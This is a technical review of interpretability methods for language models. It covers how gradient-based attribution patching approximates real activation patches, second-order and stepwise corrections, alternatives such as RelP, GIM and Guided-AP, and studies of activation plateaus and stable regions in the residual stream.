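The gradient estimates predicted the effects of real patches very well for GR00T N1.7 but were almost useless for π0.5, where the Pearson correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.089. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about half the time. The reported r and p imply about 60 comparisons, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.33. The data are therefore compatible with a weak relationship, but not with one nearly as strong as GR00T's.

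Reversed directions produced the most striking errors. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, the gradient estimates had the wrong sign and were dozens to hundreds of times too small in magnitude. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while the real effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as the cause. Reversed directions do not explain the whole failure, though, because leaving them out barely changed the Pearson correlation.

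The size of the patched activations doesn't explain the difference between GR00T and π0.5 either, at least not alone. The patches replaced the attention output of a whole layer in both models. Kramár and colleagues are wary of patches this large, but they caused no trouble in GR00T. How the instruction reaches the action expert may also matter. GR00T uses separate attention layers, while in π0.5 the action expert and the language model share their attention. But the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment can't isolate the reason.

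Wulff and Cangelosi used the gradient estimates to choose which layers to patch, so the failure of those estimates also affects that choice. In π0.5, where the estimates were unrelated to the true effects, the researchers could easily have missed important layers. Patching every layer on a smaller sample of moments would show whether they did. This would take little compute, because even the longer action expert they describe, GR00T's, has only 32 layers.

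### When the gradient answers the question

The gradient directly measures local sensitivity, such as how much a small error in one activation would change the output, so no patch is needed to confirm it. In a saturated attention head, for example, a gradient near zero correctly indicates that small errors in the head's scores barely change its output. The first-order effect is also very accurate for small enough changes, because its error shrinks with the square of the patch's length, as Zhang and Wang's analysis shows. Halving a short patch roughly halves its effect but cuts the error to about a quarter.

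When the goal is to measure the effect of replacing an activation with its counterpart from another prompt, the gradient is useful only for choosing which patches to run. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then testing them with more rigorous methods. A high score is a reason to run the patch and report the effect it measures. A low score is weaker evidence, especially for queries and keys, so a researcher who wants to claim that a component is irrelevant should patch it too.

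## Checking and correcting a gradient estimate

Running every patch would reveal which gradient estimates are badly wrong, but it would require the computation that gradients are meant to save. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to identify and improve unreliable estimates with less computation.

### The term that the gradient leaves out

The first-order effect treats the response curve as a straight line. Keeping one more term of the Taylor series gives

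M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the metric at a. The term ½ δᵀHδ is the error caused by the metric's curvature at a, and Φ is the remaining error. Zhang and Wang show that Φ is at most L|δ|³/6, where L limits how fast the Hessian changes as the activation moves away from a. Halving δ therefore divides this bound by eight and the quadratic term by four.

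The Hessian for one residual stream vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million. The researcher needs only one number from it and can compute that number with a Hessian-vector product, without building the matrix.

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep a record of the calculation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and δ. This is a single number that depends on a.
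3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is the vector Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ and δ, and halve it.

For example, suppose the metric is a₁a₂ and the patch moves the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so δ is (−1, −1). The gradient is (a₂, a₁), and its dot product with δ is −a₁ − a₂, which equals −2 at (1, 1). Differentiating −a₁ − a₂ gives Hδ = (−1, −1), so the quadratic term is ½ δ·Hδ = ½ × 2 = 1. The corrected estimate is −2 + 1 = −1, which equals the effect of the patch.

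Zhang and Wang turn the quadratic term into a reliability score by dividing its size by the size of the first-order effect:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

The score is 0.5 in this example. A score near 0 means that the quadratic term hardly changes the estimate, and a score of 1 means that it could double the estimate or cancel it. The suggested rule is to correct components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. If the first-order effect is zero, the score is set to infinity, so the component is always flagged.

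### Correcting the saturated head

In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, the metric is 10p, where p is the attention weight on the landmark's name. Its second derivative with respect to the score s is 10p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). For the patch from s = 6 to s = −2, the quadratic term is ½ × 64 × (−0.0245) = −0.79. Adding it to the first-order effect of −0.20 gives −0.98, still far from the true effect of −8.78.

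In the other direction, the correction makes the estimate worse. At s = −2 the second derivative is 0.80, so the quadratic term is +25.6. Adding it raises the first-order estimate from +8.40, which was close to the true +8.78, to +34.0, although the metric cannot exceed 10.

Both failures happen because the correction applies the curvature at the starting point to the whole patch. At s = 6 the curve has barely begun to bend, so the correction undershoots. At s = −2 the curve is bending sharply upwards, and the fitted parabola keeps rising after the curve has levelled off.

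The remedy is to split the patch into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and the quadratic term at the start of each step, and add up the estimates from all the steps.

| Estimate | From s = 6 to −2 | From s = −2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.20 | +8.40 |
| One correction | −0.98 | +34.0 |
| Two steps | −10.89 | +8.40 |
| Four steps | −9.49 | +9.21 |
| Eight steps | −8.94 | +8.90 |
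| True effect | −8.78 | +8.78 |

Zhang and Wang prove an upper bound on the remaining error that shrinks as 1/K², where K is the number of steps. From s = 6, going from four steps to eight cuts the error from 0.71 to 0.15, slightly better than the factor of four that the formula suggests. For a single step, the bound is of little use here because it is about 17.5, and the metric can't change by more than 10.

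Plain gradients are even more accurate in this case. The four slopes at s = 5, 3, 1 and −1 gave an estimate of −8.90 earlier, which is closer to the true value than the estimate from eight corrected steps, and took four backward passes instead of 16. They are accurate because each slope is taken at the middle of its step rather than the start.

The reliability score is 3.98 at s = 6 and 3.05 at s = −2, so it flags both estimates. The flag is correct at s = 6, where the error is over 40 times the estimate, but it is a false alarm at s = −2, where the first-order estimate is only 4% too small.

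The score can also be zero when the error is large. At s = 0 the second derivative is zero, so the score is zero for every patch, but a patch of −8 has a first-order effect of −20 and a true effect of −5.00. For a neuron in the flat part of a ReLU, the gradient and Hessian are both zero, so the infinite score flags the neuron, but the correction is also zero.

### Where the curvature comes from

Suppose a neuron receives an input z and outputs f(z). Differentiating the metric twice with respect to z gives

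d²M/dz² = M″(f) × f′(z)² + M′(f) × f″(z)

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from nonlinearities in the later layers, and the second comes from the neuron's own activation function.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises downstream. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without correction.

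The conclusion must hold for attention heads. The patched activations were the heads' outputs, and only a linear map lies between those outputs and the residual stream, so any curvature must arise later in the network.

For neurons, the paper's own results suggest the opposite, that the activation function causes most of the first-order error when the gradient is taken at the input. Overwriting a neuron's input is equivalent to overwriting its output, but the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% with the gradient taken at the input and 4.3% with it taken at the output. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. The samples of neurons were not identical, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The activation function can be the main source of error even though the local correction failed, because the correction, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out the factor M′(f), which converts curvature in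 the neuron's output into curvature in the metric.

This supports Kramár and colleagues' practice of measuring neurons after the activation function, which requires no extra computation. A second-order correction then reduced the error by only another 2 to 7%.

### Tests on language models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the John and Mary task, they swapped the names. For factual recall and predicting the year a war ended, they replaced one early token with a random one. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

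Their main measure is the top-5 relative error. They average the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, then divide by the range of the true effects over all components.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
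| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| GPT-2, year of a war | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

In GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, one correction removed a third of the error and five steps removed most of it. In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error on the same task, much as it did from s = −2 in the example. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the patches being too large for a single quadratic approximation. Five steps removed the overshoot but left the error only slightly below the plain gradient's.

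According to the paper's text, one correction reduces the top-5 error for attention heads by 72 to 90%. The main table doesn't support this, since the reduction is only 4 to 62% in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task, and the error rises for Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task. The only larger reduction is for Gemma-2-2B on the year task, where the error falls from 7.41% to 0.62%. But according to a note to the table, that task is incompatible with Gemma because its tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, so this result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

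The figure of 72 to 90% matches an appendix table, but that table reports the reduction in median error over all heads. Most heads have small effects, and their median error was only 4 to 7% before correction. The correction therefore works well for the typical head but much less reliably for the few heads that a researcher is trying to find.

The size of the patch also affects the error of the gradient estimate. In Gemma-2-2B, the median first-order error was 7.4% for a random token, 16.1% for values resampled from another prompt and 18.3% for zeros. One correction still removed 78 to 90% of that error. The same correction cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M when the prompts swapped one entity for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum.

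On the factual tasks, the top-5 error was still between 32% and 64% after five steps in all five models tested. Adding up gradients along a patch should converge to the true effect, but in Gemma-2-2B, five corrected steps and ten steps of integrated gradients both differed from the measured effects by about 40.6% on average. These similar errors make it doubtful that more steps would help, though they don't prove that the two methods gave the same estimates. One possible explanation is that the estimates and the real patches may not correspond to exactly the same intervention.

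The same doubt applies to the claim that the correction takes 3.5 times less compute than integrated gradients in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang compare five corrected steps, which take ten backward passes and leave an error of 18.03%, with 35 steps of integrated gradients, which leave 18.47%. But ten steps of integrated gradients, which also take ten backward passes, leave only 17.26%. With equal compute, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the corrected steps did better on the other two.

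### A misranked head, and how many errors the score catches

Layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small belongs to the known circuit for the John and Mary task. Patching the head gives an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The gradient estimate is 0.174, which is too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags its gradient estimate as unreliable.

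A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have found L4H11 only with the correction. One who kept the top ten would have missed it either way. The correction matters mostly near such cut-offs. Over the whole list, the rank correlation with real patching barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, using it to find estimates with more than 50% relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is usable, while a high score is mainly a reason to check it.

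The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. When Zhang and Wang grouped components by the size of the patch or of the true effect, the area was above 0.97 in all but the lowest quarter. But users don't know a component's true effect until they patch it, so they can't count on this accuracy in advance.

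The choice of threshold also involves a trade-off between computation and accuracy. In GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, correcting only components that scored above 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. In three other models, 7 to 19% of components scored above 0.3, and correcting those reduced the median error by only 10 to 30%.

### When the real patch is cheaper

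A second-order correction to the estimate for one component takes one forward pass and two backward passes. Patching that component takes only one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The correction can therefore save time only if one calculation corrects the estimates for many components.

Zhang and Wang use one calculation for all the components. They differentiate with respect to all of them together and read off each one's part of the result, which takes 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But each part then also includes the curvature between that component and all the others, which does not belong in the effect of patching it alone. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured this extra curvature in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads included, it was typically 77 times as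 large as a head's own curvature.

Integrated gradients also takes a lot of compute. To estimate isolated effects in Llama-3.1-8B, it needs ten forward and backward passes for each of 1,024 heads, or about 25 GPU-days per task by Zhang and Wang's estimate. They treat it as the most accurate method but infeasible at this scale. Patching all 1,024 heads measures the effects without error and takes 1,024 forward passes, about a thirtieth of the compute.

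Zhang and colleagues timed these methods on the John and Mary task, using layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. The derivative methods corrected the estimates for 256 neurons per layer, one neuron at a time, and kept the gradient estimates for the rest. The overall error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
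|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.29 | 1.474% |
| Real patches of the largest estimates | 2.61 | 1.292% |
| One second-order correction | 18.69 | 1.321% |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 73.76 | 1.313% |
| Five-step correction | 169.23 | 1.313% |
| Real patches of every neuron | 125.24 | 0% |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. Even a single correction took seven times as long as patching the neurons with the largest estimates, and it left a larger error. It is therefore usually more sensible to patch flagged components than to correct their estimates. The quadratic term is more useful for explaining why an estimate failed.

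### Methods with other targets

Several related methods estimate the effects of joint changes rather than isolated patches. The circuit-discovery variants of integrated gradients, called EAP-IG, move all the activations, or all the input embeddings, together from one prompt's values to the other's. Each step uses one forward and backward pass to compute gradients for every edge, so ten steps take ten forward and backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads. The resulting scores divide up the effect of the joint change, so even perfect integration would not make them equal to the effects of isolated patches.

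GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, also targets joint changes. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) start with a head that divides its attention equally between two positions carrying the same information. Suppressing either attention score alone changes nothing, because the softmax moves the weight to the other position, so the gradient for each score is near zero. This is correct for an isolated patch but misleading about whether the two scores matter together.

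GIM changes the backward pass by raising the softmax temperature to flatten the softmax, treating the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, and halving the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with the product 4X × 5X. Reducing X from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate of that drop is 360.

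However, whether halving the gradient improves the estimate depends on the size of the change. If X falls only from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 12, and the halved gradient gives 6. The second-order correction is exact in both cases because the product is a quadratic function of X.

*MIB*, the circuit benchmark, shows how different these goals are. One of its scores measures how much of a behaviour survives when the researcher keeps only the top-ranked edges, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A higher score is better, and it can exceed 1 because the circuit may leave out edges that work against the right answer. Edin and colleagues report these results.

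| How edges are scored | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patch of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG on the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Real patches measure each edge's isolated effect exactly, but in Qwen they produce worse circuits than GIM or EAP-IG. In Zhang and Wang's tests on GPT-2 and the John and Mary task, GIM estimated isolated effects less accurately than the ordinary gradient, with a top-5 error of 54.71% compared with 18.07%. A high benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a method estimates individual patches well.

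Relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), is meant to estimate isolated effects. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining classifiers. At a neuron, the coefficient is the output of the activation function divided by its input, instead of the derivative. Multiplying this ratio by the change in input gives the exact change in the neuron's output when the input drops to zero. RelP also treats attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constants. It needs no more passes through the network than attribution patching.

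On 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts, the correlation between estimated and real effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 with the gradient to 0.956 with RelP. RelP also did better on the residual stream, where Nanda had attributed the poor gradient estimates to layer normalisation. This supports his suggestion to treat the scaling factor as a constant, although the experiment changed several rules at once, so the effect of that one is unknown. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

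Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. RelP's results are therefore better evidence for its ranking of effects than for its estimates of their size. RelP also holds attention weights constant, so it is unsuitable for estimating the effects of queries and keys. In the saturated head, it would estimate that changing the attention score has zero effect.

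Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients for finding subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many components that are easier to interpret. The circuits found with RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients, and RelP required much less computation.

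### Learning corrections from a few real patches

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used real patches to measure the gradient's errors, then applied what they learned to components they had not patched. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error on the test prompts, and a component's error on earlier prompts strongly predicted its error on the test prompts. Their method, Guided-AP, uses this regularity in two ways.

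The first method works within a single prompt and needs no earlier data. Suppose the researcher can run 256 real patches on a layer of neurons. They use 64 on a sample drawn equally from neurons with small, medium and large gradient estimates, and calculate the median error of the estimates in that sample. They use the other 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then add the median error to the gradient estimate of every neuron they haven't patched.

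Correcting by the median error works better than correcting by the mean because a few errors are very large. Suppose five estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, a total absolute error of 1.02. Adding the median error, 0.03, to each estimate reduces the total to 0.89, while adding the mean, 0.204, raises it to 1.39.

The method reduced the average error by 17 to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The separate sample is essential because the neurons with the largest estimates are not typical of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from 256 of those neurons, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

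The plain gradient's error was already small, so these gains are small in absolute terms. In the timing comparison above, the plain gradient had an error of 1.474%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 0.952%, taking 2.69 seconds per layer. Guided-AP makes little difference to someone who only wants the ten most important neurons, since patching the neurons with the largest estimates already found nearly all of them.

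The second use is to correct averages over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 real patches on 50 calibration prompts, calculated each attention head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

On factual recall, correcting the gradient estimates reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any patches on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measured effects as the averages instead gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than those of the corrected estimates.

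The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had patched heads mainly on the prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. Patching each head on a random selection of prompts would avoid this bias but use more patches on heads with small effects.

They also project how many prompts an analysis needs before the calibration is worth the compute it takes. Where the average correction helped, it needed about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Using the learned errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt needed between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was a better use of the same compute in every setting.

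## Varying the size of the perturbation

A full patch tests one size of change, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes at size zero. A sweep covers the sizes between these two and beyond the full patch. The researcher moves the activation in a fixed direction in many steps and records the output at each one. In language models, the output often barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. When this happens, the gradient at size zero predicts the effect of a larger change very poorly.

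Other experiments seem to contradict this. Some found that the output changes in strict proportion to the perturbation, and one found that a network amplifies tiny perturbations and absorbs larger ones. Much of the disagreement arises because the perturbations in these experiments differ in size by a factor of several thousand.

### Running a sweep

Most of the experiments below follow roughly the same procedure.

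1. Run the model on a short prompt and store one activation, usually the residual stream in an early layer at the last token.
2. Choose a direction, such as the difference between this activation and one from another prompt.
3. Move the activation along that direction in many steps, from much less than the distance between two real activations to somewhat more.
4. At each step, overwrite the activation, run the remaining layers and measure how far the output has moved.
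5. Repeat with random directions and other prompts, and compare the curves.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, increased the perturbation in 100 steps of length 0.5. The activations had a length of about 56, and two activations from different prompts were about 40 apart, so the perturbations ranged from about 1% to 125% of that distance. Logarithmic spacing would work better for studying much smaller changes, because equal steps skip almost all of the small sizes.

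Moving in a straight line also changes the activation's length. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length, for example, makes the activation 41% longer, and whatever later layers add to the residual stream then counts for less. To change only the direction, a researcher can rotate the activation a by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · u

Here u is the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. The rotation moves the activation a distance of 2|a| sin(α/2), which is 35% of |a| at α = 20° and 68% at α = 40°.

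Length matters less when the sweep runs between two real activations. With the figures for GPT-2 small, the midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of about 52, only 7% less than that of the endpoints.

### Random directions as controls

Any sufficiently large change to the activations will disrupt the output, so a jump in the output along an interesting direction means little unless random directions behave differently. The simplest control draws each entry of the random direction independently. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a fairer control draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

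Lee (2024) identified a further problem in earlier sweeps, which defined the direction as a target minus the original activation. Moving in that direction adds the target and removes the original at the same time, so the response mixes the two effects. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) proposed a random direction that does not use the original activation.

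The new control changed an earlier conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations imperfectly. Their reconstruction errors had appeared to damage the output far more than random changes of the same length, but no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with the new control.

### Some metrics start flat

The choice of metric can make a response look flat when it isn't. KL divergence has zero slope at the starting point, which is why edge attribution patching can't use it. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) also has zero slope there, so both metrics grow with the square of a small change.

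Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability. Raising the logit difference by 2 produces a KL divergence of 0.434, while raising it by 0.2 produces only 0.005. A tenth of the change gives about 1/87 of the divergence, so a plot of divergence against perturbation size would start out flat even if the logits responded linearly.

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, measured this in a real model by shrinking one token's vector by a small fraction. The L2 (straight-line) distance between the original and perturbed states grew in proportion to the fraction, while the cosine distance grew with the square of the fraction. Giglemiani and colleagues also preferred L2 distance, because KL divergence tended to obscure the structure of plateaus.

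### The rounding floor

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which limits how small a useful perturbation can be. The 16-bit format FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00049 (2⁻¹¹) apart. If 0.0001 is added to 0.75, the result rounds back to 0.75.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) ran into this limit in *Chaos in reason*. As they reduced the perturbation, the response shrank with it until it reached a constant floor that matched the spacing of 0.00049. Results from perturbations below that point reflect rounding rather than the network's response to the perturbation.

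The floor depends on the number format. In the same range, the spacing is 0.0039 in bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, and about 0.00000006 in 32-bit numbers. The smallest perturbations in a sweep should therefore be run in 32-bit. A simple check is to halve the smallest perturbation and see whether the L2 response also halves.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. If these activations also had a norm of about 56, a 40° rotation moved them by about 38, nearly the distance between activations from two different prompts.

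KL divergence always starts flat as the perturbation grows from zero, but this can't fully explain the plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel found no such plateau in KL divergence when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. Giglemiani and colleagues found a similar contrast using L2 distance, with the output staying stable over a longer distance around real activations than around random ones. The stability therefore seems to be a property of activations that the model actually produces.

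How soon the output changes depends on the direction of the perturbation. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the response was steepest after an average of 41 steps towards another real activation and 52 steps towards a random one. The steepest point on the way to a real activation was therefore at a distance of about 20.5 from the start, roughly halfway to an average target. The standard deviations were about 10 steps, so the two groups overlap considerably. Lee's objection applies to these directions too, because they also involved subtracting the original activation. Heimersheim later wrote that this flaw might largely explain the similar difference in his own report.

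### Stable regions with sharp boundaries

Moving from one real activation to another shows what happens beyond a plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this after the first layer of OLMo and Qwen2 models. They used prompts that differed only in their last token and tested 50 evenly spaced points between the two activations.

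For example, "The house at the end of the street was very" should continue with "quiet", while the same sentence ending in "was in" should continue with "a". As the activation moved from one prompt's value to the other's, the model's final state stayed almost constant, then jumped, then stayed almost constant again. The logit difference between the two predicted words followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues concluded that each activation lay in a stable region and that the path crossed a single boundary.

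Pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and another ending in "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the activations from such prompts lie in the same region. Their plots divide each distance by the distance at the end of the path, so they show the shape of the response but not its size. A straight line could therefore represent a tiny change within one region or a large but gradual change. The absolute distances would distinguish the two.

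The boundaries develop during training. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the median curve was nearly straight in randomly initialised models. It became sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger models. In two-dimensional slices through the activations of OLMo-7B, a smooth gradient of outputs gradually separated into distinct regions.

Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces of the network, so the network is not linear throughout a stable region. A network with ReLU activations is exactly linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of sign changes among the units of Qwen2-0.5B's last layer on paths that seemed to cross one boundary between stable regions.

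Similar behaviour appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. This is puzzling because a later study found clear plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. That study rotated the activations and measured the response at a different layer, but nobody has shown that these differences explain the disagreement.

### How many small effects make a plateau

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. The curve became flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with each successive layer. This sharpening depended mainly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, although early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found that the jump was still present but smoother when they perturbed Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1.

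A toy calculation shows how slight effects can accumulate. Let t be the position between two activations, with 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and suppose each layer changes it to

0.8t + 0.2(3t² − 2t³)

Each layer leaves both endpoints and the midpoint unchanged. Its slope is 0.8 at the ends and 1.1 in the middle, so the curve for one layer is almost straight. But slopes multiply across layers, so after 20 layers the slope is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012 at the ends and 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 in the middle. Moving the input from 0 to 1 still moves the output from 0 to 1.

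Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested which components were responsible for the plateaus. When they fixed the output of every MLP at its average over the sweep, so that only the attention layers could respond to the changing activation, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs instead had little effect.

The MLPs were also most sensitive at the boundary. At each point in the sweep, Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated the Jacobian of each MLP, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The norm of this matrix was low on the plateaus and peaked where the output jumped.

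A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation produced almost identical curves, so the normalisation was not necessary for their shape. But its creators had removed the normalisation from a trained model and then fine-tuned it, so other parts of the network may have taken over the normalisation's role.

### Wealth, gender and the exponent

One explanation for plateaus is that networks correct errors. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. Each active feature then produces a weak false signal along the directions of the others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress weak signals while still responding to real ones.

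If this is right, a plateau should end sooner along the direction of a real feature than along a mixture of two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They built a Gender direction in Gemma-2-9B by averaging the difference in activations over pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and built a Wealth direction in the same way.

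They rotated activations at layer 2 towards Wealth, towards Gender and towards many mixtures of the two. For each direction, they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, at which the state in the second-to-last layer had moved by a fixed distance. They set this distance at half the largest response that the less responsive of the two directions could produce, and used the median response over 30 short pieces of web text.

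Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which Wealth and Gender alone break the plateau. A mixture has a mixing angle φ, which is 0° for pure Wealth and 90° for pure Gender, and it breaks the plateau at some angle α. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the breaking points form an ellipse, and if the two directions break the plateau at the same angle, so does every mixture. With a larger p, the boundary bulges outwards, so a mixture has to move further to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, the plateau breaks only when the movement along Wealth or Gender reaches that direction's own threshold.

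For Wealth and Gender, p was 2.40. The equation implies that when α₁ and α₂ are equal, sin α for an even mixture is sin α₁ times 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1.06 here. So if each direction alone broke the plateau at 30°, an even mixture would break it at about 32°.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. MELBO searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers, without using labelled examples. The principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. Each random difference is the average difference between randomly paired activations. The random differences are the strictest control because they lack only the shared concept.

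| Direction | Median exponent | Mean, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

The result for concepts also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and changes to the layer, metric, threshold and type of text, the median exponent ranged from 2.11 to 2.50. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

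The effect is consistent but small. An exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either pure direction, measured by sin α. The true features might have larger exponents. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But that network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't infer the value for a language model from it.

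A gradient would not have shown this effect. For a very small perturbation v, the change in the later state is Jv, where J is the Jacobian of all the layers in between. The perturbations that produce a given L2 response then form an ellipse. This gives p = 2 if the effects of the two directions are perpendicular in the later layer. If they overlap, the ellipse is tilted, and fitting the equation to a single pair could give p above or below 2. Repeating the fits with one direction reversed would be a useful check, because it would reverse this error.

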